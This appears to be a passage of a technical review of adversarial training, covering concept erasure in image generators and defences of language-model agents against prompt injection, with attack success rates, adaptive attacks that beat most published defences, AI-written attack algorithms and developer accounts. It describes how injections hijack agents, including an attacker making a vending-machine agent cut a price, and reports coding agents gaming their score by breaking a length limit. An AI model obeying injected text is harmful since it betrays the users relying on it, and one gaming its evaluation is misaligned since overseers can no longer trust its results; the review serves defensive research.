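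The whole process took 4 minutes in the team's tests, compared with 1,170 minutes for AdvUnlearn, which spent 950 of them on attacks. For nudity, S-GRACE cut UnlearnDiffAtk's ASR from AdvUnlearn's 21.13% to 12.68% and Ring-A-Bell's from 16.90% to 5.63%, with almost the same picture quality. It was also more robust than AdvUnlearn for all four objects, but its FID was slightly worse for each of them. For churches, for example, the FID was 15.97 for S-GRACE and 14.94 for AdvUnlearn. (The original model scored 14.05 in this study and 16.70 in the AdvUnlearn study, so FIDs from the two can't share a scale.)

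Most of S-GRACE's robustness depends on the guide. Without it, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 73.94% of the nudity prompts. S-GRACE's lead over AdvUnlearn also depends on which model writes the ordinary prompts. When Llama 3 wrote them instead of GPT-4, the ASR was 23.94%, slightly above AdvUnlearn's.

Yin and colleagues also tried erasing broader concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded on 37.62% of prompts after they erased violence, and on 73.47% after they erased illegal activity. Each concept can be named in a word or two but covers images that have little in common. For both, the attacks found during training often drifted away from the concept, so the model had little to learn from.

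### AEGIS: a different erasure target

In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness to erasing only a single word. A model with "church" erased may still respond to "chapel" or "cathedral", and an attack can use the related concepts that remain. They found that ESD greatly changed the noise predictions for the erased word and its closest synonym, but barely changed them for more distant related words.

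AEGIS therefore searches for an embedding $c'$ that should represent the whole group of related words. It minimises

$$\big\lVert n_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c')-n_{\theta}(z_t,t,c_e)\big\rVert^2+\big\lVert n_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c')-n_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_e)\big\rVert^2$$

which brings the original model's prediction for $c'$ close to both models' predictions for the erased word. AEGIS then uses $c'$ in place of the word when it computes ESD's target. It also attacks the prompt as AdvUnlearn does, so each update involves two searches, of one step each. Adding the new target to the denoiser version of AdvUnlearn cut UnlearnDiffAtk's ASR for nudity from 64.79% to 5.63%.

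The second change removes the need for ordinary prompts. AEGIS protects other content by keeping the weights close to their original values, but only when erasure would move them further away. If $g_e$ is the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_r=\theta-\theta_0$ is the change in the weights so far, the update uses

$$g_e-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r\qquad\text{when }\langle g_e,g_r\rangle<0$$

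and plain $g_e$ otherwise. Suppose a model has two weights, the second of which has already risen by 1, so $g_r=(0,\,1)$. If $g_e=(2,\,-1)$, an ordinary step would lower the first weight and raise the second further. With $\omega=1$, the update becomes $(2,\,0)$, which changes only the first weight. The value of $\omega$ starts at zero, so early training can concentrate on erasure.

Li and colleagues report large gains over AdvUnlearn, but they compare AEGIS with the weaker denoiser version. For nudity, they list AdvUnlearn's ASR as 64.79%, whereas the text-encoder version had reached 21.13%. The FID they list beside it, 19.34, belongs to the text-encoder version. Since they largely followed Zhang and colleagues' test settings, a comparison with the original results is reasonable:

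| Erased content | AdvUnlearn, text encoder | AEGIS, denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 8.45% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 12% |
| Churches | 6% | 6% |
| Parachutes | 14% | 16% |
| Tench | 4% | 6% |
| Garbage trucks | 8% | 8% |

AEGIS is clearly more robust to UnlearnDiffAtk for nudity, where its FID of 17.43 is also better. It has no advantage on the other five concepts and does worse on Van Gogh's style. Its main improvement is making denoiser training competitive at all. It is also faster, taking 2 hours on the team's hardware, compared with 31 for AdvUnlearn and 5.4 for the one-step version.

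### TEA: competition without an attack

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, train the text encoder against a small network, the discriminator, instead of searching for adversarial prompts. They write 50 prompts that contain the concept and pair each with five safe ones. If the concept is churches, they might pair "a church on a hill" with "a barn on a hill". The discriminator learns to tell from the encoder's output whether a prompt contains the concept, while the encoder learns to make the two kinds of prompt indistinguishable. Another loss keeps the encodings of the safe prompts near their original values.

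In TEA, two networks compete, as in adversarial training, but no step searches for a prompt that makes the image generator fail. This makes TEA a useful comparison for methods that include such a search.

The team proves a bound on how often the trained model draws the concept:

$$R_{\text{concept}}\ \le\ R_{\text{safe}}+\max_{h}\Big|\Pr\big[h(\text{concept})=1\big]-\Pr\big[h(\text{safe})=1\big]\Big|$$

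$R_{\text{concept}}$ and $R_{\text{safe}}$ are the rates at which the two kinds of prompt produce the concept. The last term is the largest difference, over all classifiers $h$, between the rates at which $h$ flags the two kinds of encoded prompt. If safe prompts produce a church 1% of the time, and the best classifier flags 8% of the encoded church prompts and 3% of the safe ones, then church prompts produce a church at most 6% of the time. The bound applies to the average over a given distribution of prompts, so an attacker can look for rare exceptions, as with DAT's fidelity bound.

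TEA trains in about 5 seconds, while the team puts AdvUnlearn's training time at about 15 hours. They tested both on ready-made attack prompts for nudity from three collections. The two were about equally robust, with an average ASR of 1.14% for TEA and 1.38% for AdvUnlearn. TEA's pictures matched ordinary captions better than AdvUnlearn's, with a CLIP score of 30.72 compared with 29.17. The original model scored 31.45.

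The team found a clearer weakness in AdvUnlearn when they erased a celebrity's identity. Only 70.8% of AdvUnlearn's pictures for that celebrity's name contained a detectable face, compared with at least 96.8% of TEA's. Pictures without a face count as successful erasures, even though the user asked for a picture of a person.

In a version with ten erased celebrities, the team also ran UnlearnDiffAtk directly on the models. The attack succeeded on 4% of prompts against TEA and 6% against AdvUnlearn, a difference of one picture in 50. The team reports that TEA also had the lowest ASR under direct attack for nudity, but shows those results only in a chart. TEA's results strengthen the doubt about AdvUnlearn's inner loop, since changes to the text encoder can apparently give similar robustness without one.

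TEA's robustness also depends on aligning every token of the prompt. When the team aligned only the words that named the concept, the ASR on one set of attack prompts rose from 1.2% to 28.3%. The encodings of neighbouring words also carry traces of the concept.

### Robustness transfer between attacks

The next table gives the attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion v1.4. It also includes ESD and STEREO, which trains against CCE's learned embeddings. The AEGIS and TEA rows come from those methods' own studies. The others come from Yin and colleagues, who reused some earlier results.

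| Method | Attack used in training | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | None | 75.00% | 80.00% | 26.06% | Not reported |
| AdvUnlearn | Prefix embedding, Prompting4Debugging's loss | 19.72% | 21.13% | 16.90% | 57.75% |
| STEREO | CCE | 29.58% | 30.99% | 7.75% | 5.63% |
| S-GRACE | Prefix embedding, UnlearnDiffAtk's loss with a guide | 14.79% | 12.68% | 5.63% | 59.86% |
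| AEGIS | Prefix embedding, Prompting4Debugging's loss | 12.06% | 8.45% | 3.52% | Not tested |
| TEA | None | 2.21% (ready-made prompts) | Chart only | 0.00% (ready-made prompts) | Not tested |

Training on prefix embeddings protected models against attacks that use the same kind of search to produce real text. Ring-A-Bell is a better test of transfer because it never uses the altered model. AdvUnlearn lowered Ring-A-Bell's attack success rate from 26.06% to 16.90%, a much smaller drop than for UnlearnDiffAtk. S-GRACE's lower rate may be partly due to its guide, which uses encodings of meaning much as Ring-A-Bell does.

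CCE succeeded on more than half the prompts against both AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE. Zhang and colleagues had measured 39.44% for AdvUnlearn, so the rate varies with the set-up, but it is high in both studies. Neither study reports a result for CCE on ESD, so AdvUnlearn might still have lowered the rate relative to ESD. STEREO, by contrast, nearly stops CCE, the attack it was trained against, but is more vulnerable than AdvUnlearn to Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk.

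TEA's low rates come from an easier test, which used ready-made prompts. On the same prompts, AdvUnlearn's ASR was 1.10% for Prompting4Debugging and 0.93% for Ring-A-Bell, compared with 19.72% and 16.90% in the table. Part of the gap for Prompting4Debugging could arise because ready-made prompts aren't tailored to the model being attacked. Ring-A-Bell never tailors its prompts to the model, so other differences, such as the choice of prompts and the threshold of the nudity detector, must also matter.

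### Beyond Stable Diffusion v1.4

A trained text encoder can replace the one in any model that uses the same encoder design. Zhang and colleagues moved AdvUnlearn's encoder from Stable Diffusion v1.4 to three related models without further training. UnlearnDiffAtk's ASR for nudity fell from 95.74% to 16.20% on version 1.5, from 83.10% to 42.96% on Protogen, and from 90.14% to 61.27% on DreamShaper. Protogen and DreamShaper are customised models whose denoisers may respond differently to the same encodings. FID also rose by about 4 points on these two models, compared with 2.4 on version 1.5. With S-GRACE's encoder, ASR was lower on Protogen (23.24%) and DreamShaper (43.97%) but higher on version 1.5 (22.70%).

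AEGIS was less robust on Stable Diffusion v2.1, which has a different text encoder and training data. UnlearnDiffAtk's ASR rose from 8.45% to 26.76% for nudity and from 12% to 28% for Van Gogh's style. AEGIS still did better than the denoiser version of AdvUnlearn, against which the attack's ASR was 58.45% for nudity and 48% for Van Gogh's style.

The studies tested newer generators only with plain or ready-made prompts. Yin and colleagues applied S-GRACE to SDXL and cut the share of plain prompts that produced nudity from 11.33% to 5.42%, but ran no attack. Farashah and colleagues trained all three text encoders of Stable Diffusion v3.5 with TEA. This lowered the average ASR of their ready-made prompts from 42.79% to 7.49%, but reduced picture quality somewhat more than competing methods did.

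They then moved two of those encoders to FLUX.1-dev, a model from another developer, without further training. The average ASR fell from 66.24% to 24.51%, but the ASR for Ring-A-Bell's prompts was still 48.10%. Many of these apparent successes showed clothed people whose bare shoulders or midriffs had triggered the detector. When the team judged the same Ring-A-Bell pictures with LlavaGuard, which rates a whole image for safety, the ASR fell from 46.84% before the transfer to 16.46% after it.

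## Adversarially trained models under attacks designed to defeat them

Most of the robustness figures so far come from teams that tested their own defence with existing attacks. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence it faces. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion needed only to change the prompt's structure to succeed against R2D2 every time. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

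### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

Ten of the twelve defences faced prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads while it works. Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a model that can act through tools, to summarise a web page of pancake recipes, and the page contains an instruction to reply "waffles" instead. If the agent obeys, it has treated a stranger's text as a command. Unlike a jailbreak, an injected instruction may be for an ordinary action, such as forwarding an email, so a model that refuses every harmful request can still follow it.

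In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked defences using gradient search, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write prompts, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the changes, and human attackers. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition. The team checked the automated attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

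| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Above 90% each |
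| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Gives the model a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Attack success rates against most of these defences were near zero in the original evaluations. The reported rate against Meta-SecAlign was 2% on AgentDojo, a public test of everyday agent tasks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. GCG and PAIR rarely worked against circuit breakers in Hu and colleagues' tests.

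Knowing how a defence worked helped attackers, but they often succeeded without that knowledge. The automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about how MELON works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. On a subset of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

Nasr and colleagues class circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign as defences that train on existing attacks. They compare the three to early work on image classifiers, where training on weak or precomputed attacks gave robustness that soon failed. In their view, classifiers have become meaningfully robust only through training on attacks optimised inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

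R2D2, CAT, MixAT and DAT all have such a loop, but none of them was among the twelve. The study is therefore strong evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks, but it provides less evidence about adversarial training in the strict sense. Data Sentinel comes closest to that, because its developers trained the detector with a min-max objective, and the attack still got past the detector. DAT's worst-case rate combines several attacks, but nobody designed any of them to defeat DAT.

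### Why a fixed test set overstates robustness

A fixed test set contains prompts that someone has already found, usually by attacking older models, and the developer may have trained on the same prompts or similar ones. Suppose a chat model learns to refuse requests for pancake recipes when they are framed as stories, and the test set contains 100 such requests. The attack success rate is 0%, but an attacker who sees the refusals will try something other than a story. A model that handles only familiar cases is still of some use in most of machine learning, but it is less useful in security because attackers can deliberately choose unfamiliar cases.

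In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and ran three attack methods against each. They first reused prompts optimised on the undefended model, then ran adaptive attacks, which optimised new prompts against the defence. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method. The reused prompts did better in the other eight, perhaps because the defence gave the search a poor signal without making the model any safer. Testers therefore need to try both reused and newly optimised prompts.

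Even a test that uses an adaptive search can overstate robustness if it omits a whole technique, however thoroughly it searches the others. *AutoPI* (2026) proposes reporting coverage, the number of distinct ways of building an injection that an attacker can make work, alongside ASR. Researchers don't yet agree on what counts as a different technique, so coverage figures from different studies may not be comparable.

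### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommended the other methods. Some of that unreliability may come from the algorithms and their settings. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents a library of more than 30 published attacks, a fixed compute budget and a script that scored how well an attack algorithm forced small open models to output random strings of tokens. An agent wrote a new algorithm, ran it, read its score and wrote another.

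The team then ran the best algorithms on Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3 that separates the user's trusted instruction from untrusted outside text and is trained to resist prompt injection. The agents had not developed the algorithms on this model or on prompt injection. The test used 50 ordinary instructions and put a 20-token suffix in the untrusted text. An attack succeeded if the model output the word "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction.

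On the 70-billion-parameter version, algorithms from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded on every instruction, and one from GPT-5.5 succeeded on 92% of them. The best earlier method reached 82% after automatic tuning of its settings. On the 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi's algorithm reached 92% and Claude's 84%.

The 82% matters more than the last 18 points for judging Meta-SecAlign, because an existing method with well-chosen settings already broke the model on most instructions. These rates aren't comparable with the 2% and 96% on AgentDojo, because making a model print one word is easier than making an agent carry out a harmful action.

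All the algorithms need white-box access, so outsiders can't run them directly on a closed service.

The agents mostly combined published ideas and tuned the settings, so Panfilov and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. The agents also cheated. Late in one run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the permitted limit and searched for lucky random seeds, which improved the score during development but not on new targets.

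Panfilov and colleagues argue that a new defence should withstand this kind of automated research before anyone accepts its robustness claims. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes a more directly adaptive version, in which coding assistants read a defence's code and write attacks in ordinary language. The assistants raised attack success rates by up to 50–60% against three prompt-injection defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON.

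### Training on thousands of similar attacks

A developer can also use automated attackers to produce training data. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), an attacker called RL-Hammer learns to write injections by reinforcement learning, with no examples to start from. It succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5 with a defence that ranks instructions by their source. A study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found that, in most of its tests, tools that found more attacks produced worse training data.

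*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes the experiment. The team ran RL-Hammer and another attacker, PISmith, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The team then retrained one version of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both versions with three attacks not used in training either one. The last column gives the result for the most successful of the three.

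| Source of training attacks | Number of attacks | Tasks hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence here and in two of the three other set-ups.

The team attributes this at least partly to repetition. An attacker that finds a working trick tends to reuse it on task after task. Once the model has learned to ignore that trick, it learns very little from another thousand rewordings, and tricks missing from the collection still work. Liu and colleagues saw the same repetition in a jailbreak attacker.

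Both tools include checks meant to enforce variety, but the checks compare wording. RL-Hammer passed its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. By the team's own measure, both collections stopped adding much variety early in the attackers' training.

The gap of eight tasks out of 40 could be due to chance, although the repeated pattern makes that less likely. The two collections came from different tools, so they differ in more than size, and the experiment doesn't show that adding attacks to a given collection does harm. The team also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks on them had already succeeded against the unprotected model. "Easier to hijack" therefore means easier than the other retrained model, and both may well be safer than the original.

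The team's method, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for using a technique it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks without an attack, compared with 61.86% before, so its robustness didn't come from completing fewer tasks. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the behaviour the model learns, these figures don't show how much the variety of attacks contributed.

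### Google's account of training Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind has published more detail than most developers about adversarial training in a product. Shi and colleagues considered an attacker who plants text in an email or document to make Gemini send the user's private information elsewhere. To train Gemini 2.5, they used these steps:

1. Write many realistic conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to invented private data.
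2. Insert injections that succeed, generated with the help of three automated attacks.
3. Produce a safe reply to each, in which the model ignores the injection and completes the user's task.
4. Fine-tune the model on these replies, and train it further with reinforcement learning.

The three attacks were TAP and Actor Critic, which generate ordinary prose, and Beam Search, which searches for strings of unrelated tokens. The team then ran each attack from scratch against the finished model. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

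| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Attack success fell by about 47 percentage points on average. As with R2D2 on Mistral 7B, training nearly stopped the token search, but attacks in prose kept much of their success. Unlike R2D2's training, Gemini's included prose attacks from TAP, yet TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability offset some of the benefit of training, since models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack this way.

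Shi and colleagues also used a fixed set of 1,799 prompts optimised against Gemini 2.0, covering five tools that weren't in the training data. The prompts succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers say that without the adaptive tests, they would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's robustness.

These results measure transfer to a new tool, because the training and the test used the same three attack algorithms. The two Gemini versions also differ in many ways besides the attack data, and the comparison doesn't include a Gemini 2.5 trained without that data. As evidence of usefulness, the team cites the model's high score on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots. The score is reassuring about general quality, but it wouldn't show whether an agent ignores legitimate instructions in documents.

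### OpenAI's accounts of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) introduced an attacker trained by self-play against a varied group of defender models. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Training used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI then used the attacker to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6.

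On a copy of an earlier public contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%. In Nasr and colleagues' earlier study, people beat the automated search, so whether people or automated attacks do better may now depend on the model and the contest.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The test environments were new, but GPT-Red's prompts had also been used to train the model, so this isn't evidence that it resists unfamiliar attackers. After OpenAI updated its results in August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted that attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often. OpenAI also reports that one class of attack, discovered by an early GPT-Red, succeeded about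 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains better tests of robustness transfer. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests on the model alone, without its production filters. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that had produced no training data, and Astra refused a high share of the whole set. It refused more than earlier models did, but the prompts had been built to defeat those models, so part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts.

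A second test used attackers that talk with the model over several turns and change strategy in response to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too. OpenAI says that it held these attackers out of training and that they differed considerably from the training attackers. This is the most direct evidence in the developers' accounts that training against some attackers protects against others.

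Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, which arrive through outside content, up from 96.23%. That is an average over single queries, so an attacker who tries repeatedly could still have a substantial chance of succeeding. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1-0.9979^{100}\approx 0.19$. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true probability could be higher or lower.

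OpenAI outlines its attackers and tests but says much less about the training. The GPT-Red announcement doesn't give the training objective or the number of attacks, and it includes no comparison with a version of GPT-5.6 trained without those attacks. OpenAI credits robustness training for Astra's gains on jailbreaks but doesn't explain what changed. Each model is more resistant than the last, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from adversarial training.

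### Attack budgets, costs and other layers of defence

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample compute because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. Developers can object that few real attackers have a research team's resources. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption, but they don't think this describes one that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day. Their success rates don't show how much a weaker attacker could do, though measures that account for compute, like those of Ehghaghi and colleagues, could help to answer that.

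Shi and colleagues aim to make attacks harder and more expensive, and don't expect training to make a model immune. A highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 without defences cost less than $10 to find. Training raised the difficulty unevenly. Beam Search found no working calendar injection for Gemini 2.5, but TAP found its best one in 2,160 queries, half as many as it had used on Gemini 2.0. Attackers can also spread the cost over many victims, since the injections in these tests had to work across different users and data.

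Combining adversarial training with a warning worked better than either defence alone. The warning, placed after the outside text, tells the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 without the warning, 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with the warning. Most of the protection came from the warning, and training added a smaller gain. The warning could stop users from sharing their own information when they want to, and Shi and colleagues expect it to work less well against attacks that require several actions.

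OpenAI takes a similar approach. In a separate account of Astra's development, it reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers and later reviews users' activity to try to catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. Nasr and colleagues caution that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but they think filters are worth having against less skilled attackers.

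Monitoring makes attacks that need thousands of queries harder to carry out, because each query is a chance for the developer to notice. An attacker can avoid this by practising elsewhere. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, and let it develop its attack on a simulated copy first. When GPT-Red then attacked the real agent, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.
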